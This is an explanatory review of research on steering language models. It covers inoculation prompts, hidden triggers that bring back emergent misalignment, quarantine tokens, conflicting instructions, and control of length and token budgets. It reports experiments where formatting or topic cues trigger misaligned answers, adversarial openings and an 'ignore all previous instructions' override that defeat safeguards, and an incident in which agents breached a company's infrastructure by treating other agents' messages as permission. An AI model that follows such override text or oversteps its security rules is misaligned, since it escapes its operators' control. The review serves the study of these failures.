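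A model can still give misaligned answers in contexts that resemble its training prompts, even if those prompts gave a good reason for the unwanted behaviour. In an existing dataset, users ask for insecure code to use in teaching, and models trained on it had seemed safe. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave almost no misaligned answers to questions asked without any classroom framing. When Dubiński and colleagues added similar classroom language to the questions, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned, even though the added text said that the answer contained no intentional errors. The figure for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

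### Training on the model's own answers

These experiments used answers that the model hadn't written. Such answers contain much that the model wouldn't predict even with a good prompt, and it may learn to associate some of this with the prompt. On-policy training, in which the model trains on answers it produced itself under the same prompt, should reduce the problem.

Dubiński and colleagues wrote a prompt that asked for obviously wrong answers to trivia questions and truthful, helpful answers to everything else. They trained one GPT-4.1 model on wrong answers from GPT-4.1 and another on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B. They removed every answer containing a word that began with "a" so that the first model would have something to learn.

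Under the training prompt, the model trained on its own kind of answers (the on-policy model) gave misaligned replies to the eight open questions 11.6% of the time, and the other model did so 21.6% of the time. None of the questions was trivia, so both models were breaking the part of the prompt that demanded truthful help. The on-policy model gave no misaligned replies under a harmless variant of the prompt or under one asking for right answers. On-policy training therefore removed the most worrying triggers in this case. It also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 a good deal, but not Qwen3-32B.

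Training on written-out reasoning may help too. For DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training prompt fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included another model's reasoning. It still fell to 6.3% when Dubiński and colleagues deleted the reasoning and kept only the final answers, so most of the improvement came from something other than the reasoning.

### Cues that nobody wrote as tags

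A model can also learn a condition that nobody deliberately put in its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations, without an inoculation prompt. Mixing in good data is a common remedy for emergent misalignment, and it seemed to work on the standard questions. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%.

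With a system prompt that asked for the answer in a template resembling a Python string, the rates were 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 when insecure code made up 20% of the training mix. They were 25.0% and 43.3% when it made up 90%. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% therefore lowered GPT-4o's rate only slightly when the template was present. The template is harmless, but everything that looked like code in training was insecure, so code-like formatting had become a tag for the unwanted behaviour. The conversations in the mix had set the default behaviour for text without that formatting.

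The cue can also be a topic. GPT-4o was trained on a set of recipes in which the 20% that were for fish contained poison and the rest were safe. It gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. These answers weren't recipes, so the model had learned to associate the sea with misaligned behaviour in general.

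Further training on good data made misaligned answers rarer but did not eliminate them. After fine-tuning on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of questions in the Python template and almost none without the template. A test with a hundred answers would probably miss a rate that low, and a tester who had never seen the training data would have little reason to try the template.

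### When the wanted behaviour disappears too

Removing the prompt can also remove what the developer hoped to keep. In the Spanish experiment, inoculating against Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) trained a model on poetic answers that stated how confident it was. They wanted the model to learn to state its confidence without picking up the poetic style. Its average score for stating confidence was 83.4 out of 100 after plain fine-tuning, but 67.9 after inoculation against the poetic style.

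If the same prompt precedes every training example, the model can tie everything it learns to that prompt's wording. Even a fixed prompt unrelated to the training data can suppress some traits this way. One remedy is to rephrase the inoculation prompt many times, so that no single wording marks the training data. For two pairs of traits, one of which was writing in French and writing in capitals, a fixed prompt almost eliminated the wanted trait at test time. Varying the wording restored the wanted trait and kept the unwanted one suppressed.

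In most other set-ups, rephrasing also brought back some of the unwanted trait. With insecure code, it eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment. Part of inoculation's apparent success may therefore come simply from the difference between training and test prompts, which suppresses wanted and unwanted behaviour alike. That part seems to vary a lot in size between set-ups, and these experiments used small models and mostly single training runs.

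### A token with a meaning taught in advance

Ordinary words in a prompt overlap with words that users write. A new token avoids the overlap, but it doesn't inoculate if it means nothing to the model. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to solve this by teaching the model the token's meaning first. They added a "quarantine" token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter base model from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 family. They then trained the model on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave in quarantine mode and behave well outside it, and on the same amount of ordinary pretraining text.

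After some general chat training, the researchers fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt that put it in quarantine mode. They did this with five versions of the advice, four of them in a distinctive style such as German or Shakespearean English. Without the quarantine token, the model gave misaligned answers to 21% of new questions of the same kind, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same prompts but without the documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The styles still appeared without the token, so the model hadn't simply ignored what it learned in quarantine.

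The same recipe was not consistently effective at 30 billion parameters. At 550 billion, misalignment fell on the broader tests but hardly at all on questions like the training data. Using more documents didn't always help. In a separate series of runs on the 120-billion-parameter model, misalignment on risky-advice questions was lowest, at 26%, with 300 million tokens of documents and rose to 38% with 1.8 billion tokens.

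O'Brien and colleagues also replaced the usual prompt, "You are an AI assistant", with prompts that named a mode in ordinary English and did not contain the new token.

| Training and test prompt | Risky-advice questions | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, no mode named | 21% | 17% |
| Documents, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
| Documents, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Documents, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |
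| No documents, no mode named | 49% | 41% |

The plain word "quarantine" cancelled nearly all of the benefit. The word alone wasn't the cause, because all four prompts gave rates of 0% and 2% before the risky-advice training. Giving the token a clear meaning may have contributed, since the model also learned which familiar words go with it.

O'Brien and colleagues trained other models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for dangerous advice and for following detailed formatting instructions. Telling these models that they were not in quarantine mode often still triggered the bad behaviour, though how strongly varied widely between runs. Adding formatting instructions to a question had a similar effect, as the Python template did in Dubiński and colleagues' experiments.

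Some of the benefit also had little to do with the documents being about safety. Control documents described a mode in which the AI system relates everything to baking or to the Golden Gate Bridge, or behaves as usual. These documents lowered misalignment on the broader tests by about 13 percentage points on average, compared with about 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. Ordinary inoculation prompting, with 64 paraphrases of a prompt requesting harmful advice, worked better than the quarantine token on risky-advice questions and about as well on the broader tests. One advantage of a special token is that a developer can stop the model from generating it, though this does not address the word "sandbox" appearing in a user's prompt.

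### Showing good behaviour without the prompt

Standard inoculation includes no examples of how the model should behave without the prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues add some in a method they call stratified inoculation, using a small set of clean examples that have the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In their main tests, clean examples made up 5% of the data, and the researchers repeated them to fill 25% of the training run. They gave these examples varied prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated facts, and instructions to do the opposite of the inoculation prompt. All other examples kept the inoculation prompt. This resembles tag dropout, except that the untagged examples are chosen for being clean.

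They tested six pairs of traits on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In three pairs the unwanted trait was harmful advice, and in the others it was flattery, writing in capitals or poetic style. They measured leakage as the average score for the unwanted trait under six kinds of prompt that didn't ask for it. The table gives averages across the set-ups. The first two columns are scores out of 100, and the last column is the rate of emergent misalignment in the three harmful-advice set-ups.

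| Training | Unwanted trait, standard prompt | Leakage, six kinds of prompt | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | – | 5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81 | – | 57% |
| Standard inoculation | 47 | 53 | 23% |
| Stratified inoculation | 17 | 22 | 8% |
| Clean examples only | 16 | 16 | 11% |

Stratified inoculation did nearly as well as training on clean examples alone, which required 20 times as many clean examples. It kept more of the wanted trait than standard inoculation in five of the six set-ups. Repeating the clean examples accounts for only part of the gain. When Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated them just as often but kept the inoculation prompt on all of them, the results were better than with standard inoculation but worse than with stratified inoculation.

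The averages do not show how much leakage remained in the financial set-up. It fell from 79 to 29 there, but training on clean data alone gave 4. In all three harmful-advice set-ups, leakage was worst under prompts structured like the inoculation prompt, such as "You give thorough financial advice", which a bank could easily write for its own assistant.

The method works less well if some of the supposedly clean examples show the unwanted trait under ordinary prompts. When 5% of the 250 clean examples (12 or 13) were mislabelled in this way, average leakage rose from 22.4 to 29.7. It reached 43.8 with a quarter mislabelled and 58.9 with half, which is worse than standard inoculation. The opposite mistake, putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt, had almost no effect on leakage. It is therefore safer to leave doubtful examples under the inoculation prompt, even if the clean set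 ends up very small, since clean sets of only 1% were useful when repeated.

An alternative is to discard the flawed data and train on the clean 5% alone. One pass over the clean data gave about as little leakage as stratified inoculation, but only a little over half of the wanted trait, on a scale where full clean training counts as 100%. Repeating the same examples for the length of a full run raised the wanted trait to 91%, compared with 97% for stratified inoculation, and lowered leakage further. But after this longer run, 287 of 600 responses in the financial set-up failed the validity check because they were too garbled to score, so the flawed examples were evidently still useful for training.

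After stratified inoculation, anyone who asks in the right words can still get the behaviour. In the capitals set-up, the score for capitals was 91 with the training prompt and 14 with other requests for capitals. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried to narrow access further by adding to the inoculation prompt a password that an operator could strip from users' messages. This worked well for capitals, with a score of 87 for the correct password and at most 7 for a missing, wrong or altered one. It worked less well for flattery, where the correct password gave a score of 75, but the same password gave 40 in square brackets and 46 when combined with an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt.

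### Whether the trade is worth making

Even in its standard form, inoculation greatly reduces misalignment on ordinary prompts. In the three harmful-advice set-ups of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, it cut the average rate from 57% to 23%. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic paper that reported reductions of 75 to 90% in reinforcement learning under production conditions, and said the company had started using the method to train Claude. Dubiński and colleagues think it worked better there because the model trained on its own answers, with reasoning, and because cheating on a task is less closely tied to general malice than a Nazi persona is. But Anthropic tested its models without the training prompt, so its result is little evidence of how they would behave under similar prompts.

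Whether inoculation lowers overall misalignment depends on how often users' prompts contain a trigger. In the worst case from the persona experiment, the inoculated model's misalignment rate was 100% under triggering prompts and zero otherwise, while the untreated model's was 31% under any prompt. Inoculation then lowers the total as long as fewer than 31% of prompts contain a trigger. In ordinary use the share would probably be far smaller, and most triggers in the experiments were weaker than this one. Judged by overall misalignment, the method is well worth using, and Dubiński and colleagues agree that it can still be beneficial.

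An average over users is less reassuring when an operator's system prompt happens to be a trigger, because every conversation on that service then includes it. The untreated model also has the practical advantage that its fault is easy to find. A fault with a 31% rate shows up in the first few answers, while a long evaluation can miss one that only certain words trigger. Developers who inoculate know what they trained on, so they can at least test the training prompt, its paraphrases, its negation, and prompts with the same structure, but users and outside auditors usually don't have that information.

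Dymkiewicz and colleagues repeated the trivia experiment on Qwen3-32B, using answers written by GPT-4.1, and compared standard with stratified inoculation under harmless prompts. The standard method gave 5 misaligned answers out of 742 and the stratified method gave 6 out of 731. Misaligned answers were too rare to show whether the clean examples had made any difference.

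## What happens when two conditions conflict

Inoculation depends on users leaving a prompt out. Users can also supply too much, so that two parts of the input call for different kinds of output.

Two conditions can conflict in three ways. A user may ask for a combination that exists but is rare, such as a funny contract. A user may ask for a combination that no text could satisfy, such as an answer wholly in English and wholly in Spanish. Or a tag may contradict the text that follows it, such as the "good" tag before a half-finished insult.

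### Rare combinations

Suppose a model has learned to write text for tag c₁ and text for tag c₂, but every training example carried only one tag. There is still a right answer for the two tags together, provided that they are independent given the text. This means that once you have read the text, knowing one of its tags tells you nothing more about the other. Bayes' rule then gives

p(x | c₁, c₂) ∝ p(x) · p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x)

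where ∝ means that the values still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. Each p(c | x) is proportional to p(x | c) / p(x), so the formula becomes

p(x | c₁, c₂) ∝ p(x | c₁) · p(x | c₂) / p(x)

The product favours texts that are likely under both tags. Dividing by p(x) avoids counting twice how common a text is in general.

Take a corpus with three kinds of text and a user who asks for something polite and vivid.

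| Kind of text | Share of corpus | Under "polite" | Under "vivid" | Average of the two | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and dull | 60% | 92.3% | 0% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Rude and vivid | 35% | 0% | 87.5% | 43.8% | 0% |
| Polite and vivid | 5% | 7.7% | 12.5% | 10.1% | 100% |

The formula yields only text that is both polite and vivid. Averaging the two distributions amounts to picking one tag at random and ignoring the other, and a model that does this produces such text 10% of the time.

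The independence assumption holds exactly here because the text determines both labels, but it can fail when labels are noisy. If the same person rated every text for both qualities, a good mood might raise both scores, and the formula would count that mood as two pieces of evidence.

Nothing in training forces a network to follow the formula, since no example had two tags. An experimenter can easily test whether it does by generating a few hundred texts with both tags and counting how many satisfy both. A developer can also label every text for both qualities from the start. In a corpus of a million texts, a combination found in only 5% of them then provides 50,000 direct examples.

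CTRL was trained on some combinations of control codes, such as the reviews code followed by a star rating. With five stars it praised a hair product, and with one star it complained about a flimsy case. Keskar and colleagues also tried a new combination, the code for a diet forum with a translation template for English and German. The model wrote a connected series of translated sentences about losing weight, although its translation data consisted of shuffled single lines. It presumably learned the continuity from the diet forum, which had longer posts. These examples are weak evidence about conflicting codes, because they were hand-picked and reported without success rates, and because writing about dieting is compatible with translating.

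### Impossible combinations

Without the polite and vivid texts, the corpus is 60% polite and dull and 40% rude and vivid. Every text now has a probability of zero under one of the two tags, so the formula gives zero for all of them. Rescaling would mean dividing zero by zero, so the result is undefined.

A neural network will produce an answer anyway. It never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so small errors in what it has learned determine the result. Suppose it gives rude text a probability of 0.1% under the polite tag and dull text 0.5% under the vivid tag. Combining these distributions by the formula yields polite and dull text 77% of the time. Swapping the two errors yields rude and vivid text 88% of the time. Both models would look almost perfect when tested with one tag at a time, so those tests would not show which tag the output would follow when the two conflict.

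A developer who has labelled the corpus for both qualities can find such conflicts before training by counting the texts that have both. In the original corpus, 65% of texts were polite and 40% were vivid. If the two qualities were unrelated, 26% of texts would have had both, but only 5% did. The ratio of 5% to 26%, which is 0.19, measures how strongly the tags conflict. A ratio of 1 means they don't conflict, and a ratio of 0 means no text in the corpus has both qualities.

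A combination with a ratio of zero may still be possible. For example, even if the corpus contains no text that is both polite and vivid, a network that has learned the two qualities separately might be able to produce it. Other combinations, such as valid JSON that is also plain prose, are impossible for any network.

If the tags are numerical scores, the software can replace an unattainable request with one that training covered. Suppose texts have scores out of 10 for politeness and vividness, and the best combinations in the data are 9 and 3, 7 and 6, and 4 and 9. If a user asks for 9 and 9, which no training text achieved, the software could condition on the closest combination, 7 and 6. If vividness matters much more to the user, the closest is 4 and 9. The model's output is more predictable because it only receives conditions that training covered, but the software should tell the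 user that it changed the request.

### A tag against the text that follows it

In Korbak and colleagues' training data, a good tag would rarely have come before an insult, because Detoxify would have scored the whole sentence far above the threshold. The training loss therefore does little to constrain how the model continues an insult that follows a good tag. The model probably follows the text rather than the tag, since it can usually predict the second half of an insult from the first half alone.

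A user can check for such a conflict before the model writes anything. Keskar and colleagues had CTRL compute how probable a given text was under each domain code, then used Bayes' rule to rank the codes. They gave every code the same prior probability, because priors based on each domain's share of the training data favoured large domains too heavily. If the user's own code ranks low for the text, the two conflict. But the ranking can be fragile. Adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" changed the top source from a forum for simple explanations to one for unpopular opinions.

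Korbak and colleagues tested how well the good tag works against prompts written to defeat it. They had InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, write openings meant to provoke offensive text, leaks of personal data or badly formatted Python. The target model received the good tag followed by the opening, and the software stopped it from generating the bad tag. The researchers scored 512 completions of each opening. They then picked four openings, favouring the most successful, and showed them to InstructGPT as examples for writing 20 more. Each attack lasted ten rounds, and they ran ten separate attacks on each model for each task.

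The average harmfulness of the responses kept rising, with no clear plateau after ten rounds. But it stayed well below the standard model's on toxicity and personal data, by up to a factor of ten.

The tagged model looks less safe when judged by the single most effective openings. The worst one for the standard model drew responses with an average toxicity of 0.96, compared with 0.16 for the tagged model. That is much lower, but still about 145 times the tagged model's average without a hostile opening. On personal data, the tagged model's worst case was higher than the standard model's, at 0.058 detected items per character against 0.036. The opening responsible was a list of five email addresses, and the model was probably just continuing the list, since 0.058 is about one item every 17 characters.

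Unlikelihood training, another method in the same study, directly lowers the probability of the words in bad sentences. It withstood the toxicity attack far better, with a worst case of 0.008. But it was the least robust method on personal data, and the model trained this way for the toxicity task was very bad at predicting the last word of a passage.

The tag keeps more of its effect if the model has trained with it for longer. A model that trained with tags throughout leaked as much personal data after ten rounds of attack as a model that got tags only in later training leaked after one. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues (2020) gave GPT-2 a short extra phase of training on about 150,000 documents, some with a toxic or nontoxic tag. With the nontoxic tag in front of a toxic opening, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell only from 88% to 84%. Extra training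 on nontoxic documents, with no tags, lowered it to 59%.

### Descriptions that backfire

A developer can skip the training and describe the desired text in words. Wang and Demberg (2024), in *RSA-Control*, tried this with the large version of GPT-2 and 1,199 strongly toxic openings. They put a sentence before each opening that described the text to follow as "polite, respectful, peaceful and clean language". The share of toxic continuations rose from 51.9% to 58.4%, and the share with profanity rose from 41.4% to 48.7%.

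Wang and Demberg suggest that in GPT-2's training data, phrases such as "the text is non-toxic" often came before sentences that a reader could take as toxic. This is plausible, since people seldom say that a text is inoffensive unless somebody might think otherwise. A model trained on web text would then learn to predict offensive text after such a phrase. Wang and Demberg take this explanation from earlier work and did not test it.

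*PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) reports the same effect in OPT-6.7B, another model not trained to follow instructions. A sentence saying that the text was not toxic raised average toxicity from 0.375 to 0.441 on toxic openings and from 0.152 to 0.200 on randomly chosen ones, so the effect doesn't require a clash with hostile text. Negation might explain this result, because a sentence that denies toxicity has to mention it, and in the inoculation experiments "Never adopt any unexpected characters" similarly brought a persona back. But Wang and Demberg's sentence had the same effect even though it contained no negation and named only good qualities.

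A description that conflicts with the text can still shift the continuation in the intended direction. Pei and colleagues also took the first 32 tokens of 1,000 negative film reviews and put a sentence in front saying that the text was very positive. The share of positive continuations rose from 14% to 37%. When they put a sentence saying the text was negative in front of positive reviews, the share of negative continuations rose from 17% to 31%. In both cases, most continuations still did not match the description.

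A trained tag avoids the problem of misleading associations because a classifier decides where it appears. The good tag appeared only before sentences with low toxicity scores, so the model saw no sarcastic uses of it. The meaning of an ordinary sentence depends on how people have used it, which the developer doesn't control. Training a model to follow instructions gives the developer some control. When Wang and Demberg asked the chat version of Llama 2 to summarise news for a primary-school student, the summaries' score on a standard readability scale rose from 54 to 76, as intended.

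### When the system and the user disagree

Chat assistants usually receive a system prompt from the application developer and a message from the user. If one asks for JSON and the other for plain prose, no output can satisfy both. Model developers therefore train models to prioritize the system prompt over the user's message, and the user's message over text from outside sources such as web pages.

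Breaking the rule can have serious consequences. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa et al., 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into parts of the infrastructure at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had taken messages from other agents as permission to override the security rules in their system messages.

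Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested which of two conflicting instructions eight open-weight models follow. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, on topics such as format, language and tone, and tested each instruction in both positions. When given only one instruction, every model followed it at least 94% of the time. When the two conflicted, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10% for Llama-3.1-8B to 96% for the highest-scoring model.

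A model might follow the system prompt only because it comes first. To check, the researchers put both instructions in the user's message. Moving one of them to the system prompt made Gemma-4-31B 45 percentage points more likely to follow it, and the two Llama models 29 and 26 points less likely. It made almost no difference for Gemma-3-27B, possibly because that model's input format attaches the system prompt to the user's message instead of keeping it separate. Gemma-3-27B commented on the contradiction in a third of its responses, but this didn't make it any more likely to follow the system prompt.

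*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by three employees of the AI security company HiddenLayer, covered more models, including commercial ones. The system prompts set rules, such as banning a word or topic or limiting tool use, and the user then asked for something that would break a rule. A separate test hid the conflicting instruction in a tool's output, such as an email the user had asked the model to summarise. The table shows how often each model followed the higher-priority instruction.

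| Model | System against user | User against tool output |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (with reasoning) | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4% | 5.4% |
| Average of 32 configurations | 84.6% | 69.6% |

Without a conflict, the average for system rules was 96.6%, so conflict lowered it by about 12 points. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those in the table and may do better. The scores are somewhat inflated, because a model that refuses to answer can pass a test of a rule that only forbids something.

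Models followed some rules much more reliably than others. They stayed within a permitted topic 97% of the time but obeyed a ban on all tool use only 53% of the time. Average compliance with the rules, measured on a shared set of direct requests to break them, rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also told the model to ignore attempts to override it.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, had already found that six models tend to follow some kinds of instruction over others, whatever their priority. Balp-Straffon and colleagues used the pair of instructions, their order and their phrasing to predict which one Llama-3.1-8B would follow, with 80% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier using the model's internal activations from just before it began to answer reached 97%. But in the two other models they examined this way, classifiers trained on one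 category of instruction did little or no better than chance on another. A developer who has measured one conflict therefore can't assume that a different one will turn out the same way.

As with trained tags, a model has to learn from examples what to do when two instructions conflict. Chen and colleagues built 9,544 deliberately artificial examples for this purpose. In one, the system prompt says to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user says to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The correct response is to treat the user's instruction as text and wrap it in the tags. Recent small models struggled with such cases before any training on them.

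Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models to prefer the right response, then tested them on four existing benchmarks of more realistic conflicts, including some with hostile tool outputs. They divided each model's score under conflict by its score without one. This ratio rose by 34 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19 for Gemma4-12B, while average performance on tasks without conflicts changed by less than 2 points. So the models had learned something general about priority from a very narrow set of examples. In a few cases the ratio exceeded 100%, meaning that a model did better with a conflicting instruction than without one. They take this as a sign that the training data should also include examples without conflicts. They did not test attacks designed against the fine-tuned models, the kind of test that kept turning up worse openings for Korbak's good tag.

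The software can stop a user from entering the good tag, because it is a special token, but it can't stop a user from writing a new instruction or claiming that the system instructions have changed. When the user's message began by telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, the two Llama models in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' study followed the system prompt at most 2% of the time. The models that gave the system prompt real priority showed no comparable drop.

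## Asking a text generator for a value outside the trained range

A user can ask for a value that no training example had, such as a 28-word sentence from a model trained on sentences of up to 20 words, or a one-star review from a model trained only on reviews with two stars or more. Whether the model can extrapolate to such a value depends partly on how the number is input to the network.

### How a number enters the network

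Suppose a model learned from sentences of 5 to 20 words, with each sentence's length as the control variable, and a user asks for a 28-word sentence.

The developer may have given each length its own learned vector, as if it were a tag. In that case, the vector for 28 was never trained, so it is meaningless and has no learned relation to the vector for 20.

A sinusoidal code represents a number c by the values of the waves sin(c/s) and cos(c/s), for many values of s between 1 and 10,000. The fastest waves repeat about every 6.3 steps, so they have nearly the same values at 28 as at 15.4. The slowest waves change steadily over the whole range and place 28 a little beyond 20. The code therefore carries some information about an unseen value, but the combination of wave values is new to the network.

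With a raw number, the first layer multiplies c by a vector of weights w. If the network has learned that more of this input means a longer sentence, it can continue the trend to 28. *CaptionSmiths* (2025), on image captions, describes a close relative of this encoding, which blends two learned vectors, one for each end of a scale from 0 to 1:

E(c) = c · E₁ + (1 − c) · E₀

A request for 1.2 would give 1.2 · E₁ − 0.2 · E₀, a point just beyond E₁ on the line through both vectors.

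### Length, rewording and star ratings

Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2021) compared these encodings in *An Empirical Study of Extrapolation in Text Generation with Scalar Control*. They trained small LSTMs and small transformers. An LSTM is an older design that reads text word by word and updates a memory, while the transformer is the design behind today's large language models. Each model received the control value at every step. When the control value was a length, the model also received the number of words written so far, in the same encoding.

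One set of models was trained on sentences of up to 20 words (counting punctuation marks) and then tested on requests for sentences of 21 to 30 words. Another set was trained on sentences of 7 to 30 words and tested on requests for fewer than 7. The table gives the share of sentences with exactly the requested length.

| Encoding | LSTM, 21–30 words | Transformer, 21–30 words | LSTM, under 7 words | Transformer, under 7 words |
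|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned vector per value | 10.0% | 11.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sinusoidal code | 8.9% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Raw number | 93.3% | 62.2% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Raw number, copied many times | 100.0% | 7.8% | 55.0% | 8.3% |

For long sentences, the raw number worked far better than the learned vectors. The LSTM's typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) was 14 words with learned vectors, about 6 with the sinusoidal code, and well under 1 with the raw number. So the sinusoidal code carried some information about length, but not enough to hit it exactly. All the percentages for long sentences are multiples of 1/90, which suggests that each model wrote only about 90 test sentences, so small differences in the table mean little.

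Giving the model the requested length as a raw number doesn't always work. Copying the number many times gives the network more chances of starting with useful weights, which helped the LSTM but ruined the transformer's results on long sentences. When paraphrasing questions to a given length, the LSTM with the raw number was accurate 94.9% of the time on untrained lengths, compared with 1.1% for the transformer. That transformer was accurate only 14.7% of the time even on lengths it had trained on, so it had hardly learned to use the number.

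A sentence can have the requested length and still be bad. When asked for a length of 18, one model trained on lengths of up to 10 described a man in a boat "looking at the fathers market behind a destination". Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick picked this example by hand.

They also trained models to control how much a paraphrase differs from the original, on a scale from 0 to 10, using only examples rated 7 or lower. On requests above 7, the LSTM's typical error was 4.9 points with learned vectors and 2.1 with the copied number. The transformer's was about 4.7 with either learned vectors or a single raw number, and 3.2 with the copied number.

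For sentiment, the models trained on Yelp reviews with two to five stars and then had to write one-star reviews, which were judged by a classifier that was about 65% accurate. The LSTM with the sinusoidal code scored highest at 37%, a small drop from the 41% it scored on the ratings it had trained on. The copied number scored 35%, and its misses were closer to the requested rating on average.

When asked for a one-star review, the LSTM with learned vectors wrote one 1% of the time. Its mean squared error was 15.7, close to the maximum of 16 that a model gets by writing a five-star review every time. The model therefore nearly always produced the best rating when asked for the worst, which no one could have predicted from the set-up.

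In the other direction, with training on one to three stars and tests on four and five, no encoding scored above 20%.

### Why length extrapolates better than sentiment

A model can count words as it writes. Suppose it receives the requested length c and the count so far t as raw numbers, and has learned weights for t that are the opposite of those for c. The first layer then receives

c · w − t · w = (c − t) · w

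which depends only on the number of words left. With 25 words written out of 28, the difference is 3, the same as with 12 written out of 15. The request is outside the trained range, but the quantity that decides when to stop is inside it. Learned vectors offer no such shortcut, since the vectors for 28 and for 25 are both untrained.

This difference is just as familiar for very short sentences, yet the models did much worse on them. A likely reason is that no training sentence in that experiment ended before its seventh word. The words so far (and, in a transformer, the position) then strongly predict that the sentence will continue, and this outweighs the control value, just as an insult outweighs a good tag placed in front of it.

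Sentiment, unlike length, has no running count that a model can compare with the requested value, and a one-star review isn't simply a longer version of a two-star review. Jain and Berg-Kirkpatrick expected the main difficulty to be words and phrases with extreme sentiment that the training reviews lacked. A model might learn from milder reviews that fewer stars mean more complaints, but it can't learn harsher insults that don't appear in them. Length is also easier to measure, because a program can count words exactly, whereas a sentiment classifier makes mistakes.

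If length control extrapolates because the model receives familiar quantities, a better choice of quantity should help. Botcazou, Amghar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Progress Ratio Embeddings*, using a model of about 400 million parameters to write news summaries. One version received the number of tokens left, encoded as sinusoidal waves. The other received the fraction of the summary already written, t/c, also encoded as waves. This fraction stays between 0 and 1 however long the requested summary is.

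Both versions were accurate at ordinary lengths, with average errors of 1.6 tokens for the countdown and 0.5 for the fraction. Summaries of several hundred tokens were rare in the training data. The countdown missed by more than 20 tokens on 10.8% of requests for 300 to 349 tokens and on 95.8% of requests for 950 to 999. The fraction missed by that much on 0.4% and 19.8% of those requests, respectively.

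The countdown also eventually reaches values that were common in training, but a model given a target of 950 tokens must first write hundreds of tokens at countdown values that were rare or absent in training. These results measure only length, so a summary could meet its target by padding.

### Token budgets for reasoning

Users of reasoning models make similar requests when they set a limit on how long the model may think before answering, usually as a number written in the prompt.

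A requested length has little effect on a model that hasn't learned to use it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school maths problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. A fourfold increase in the requested length raised the actual length by only 70%, and accuracy stayed flat. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the reasoning model R1 also exceeded the budgets in its prompts, and its answers grew only slightly when the budget increased.

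Asking for a very short output can make the output longer. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that as the token budget was lowered step by step, the output first became shorter, then grew longer again once the budget was unreasonably small, such as 10 tokens. A user who wants the shortest possible answer would therefore do better to ask for a plausible length.

Training on budgets gives much tighter control. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added "Think for n tokens" to maths problems, with n drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, with the reward

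reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 · |n − actual length|

An answer that is 1,000 tokens too long loses 0.3 points. On maths problems, the average length was within about 3% of the request. The typical error for a single answer was larger, at 18%, because overshoots and undershoots cancel out in the average. The average was off by 21% on general reasoning tasks and by 41% on general knowledge questions, so a model can miss a requested length within the trained range when the task is outside its training.

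Aggarwal and Welleck tested lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, all inside the trained range, so their results can't show what the model would do if asked for 50 tokens or 20,000. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using the same rewards with just five budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. A user of that model can also ask for a length between two trained budgets, such as 6,000 tokens.

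Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing outside the trained range in *BudgetThinker*. Their software inserts a marker into the model's reasoning after each eighth of the budget, so the markers show a fraction of the budget, as in the summarisation study. This worked better than inserting markers after a fixed number of tokens. They first fine-tuned a model on worked solutions of up to 10,000 tokens, each with a budget just above its length. They then used reinforcement learning with budgets of 6,000, 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000 tokens in turn. The table gives the share of answers to competition maths problems that ended within the budget.

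| Budgets used in reinforcement learning so far | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 47.0% | 67.8% | 76.2% | 85.6% |
| 6,000 and 4,000 | 62.8% | 78.6% | 85.8% | 93.8% |
| 6,000, 4,000 and 3,000 | 66.4% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 95.4% |
| All four in turn | 86.8% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% |
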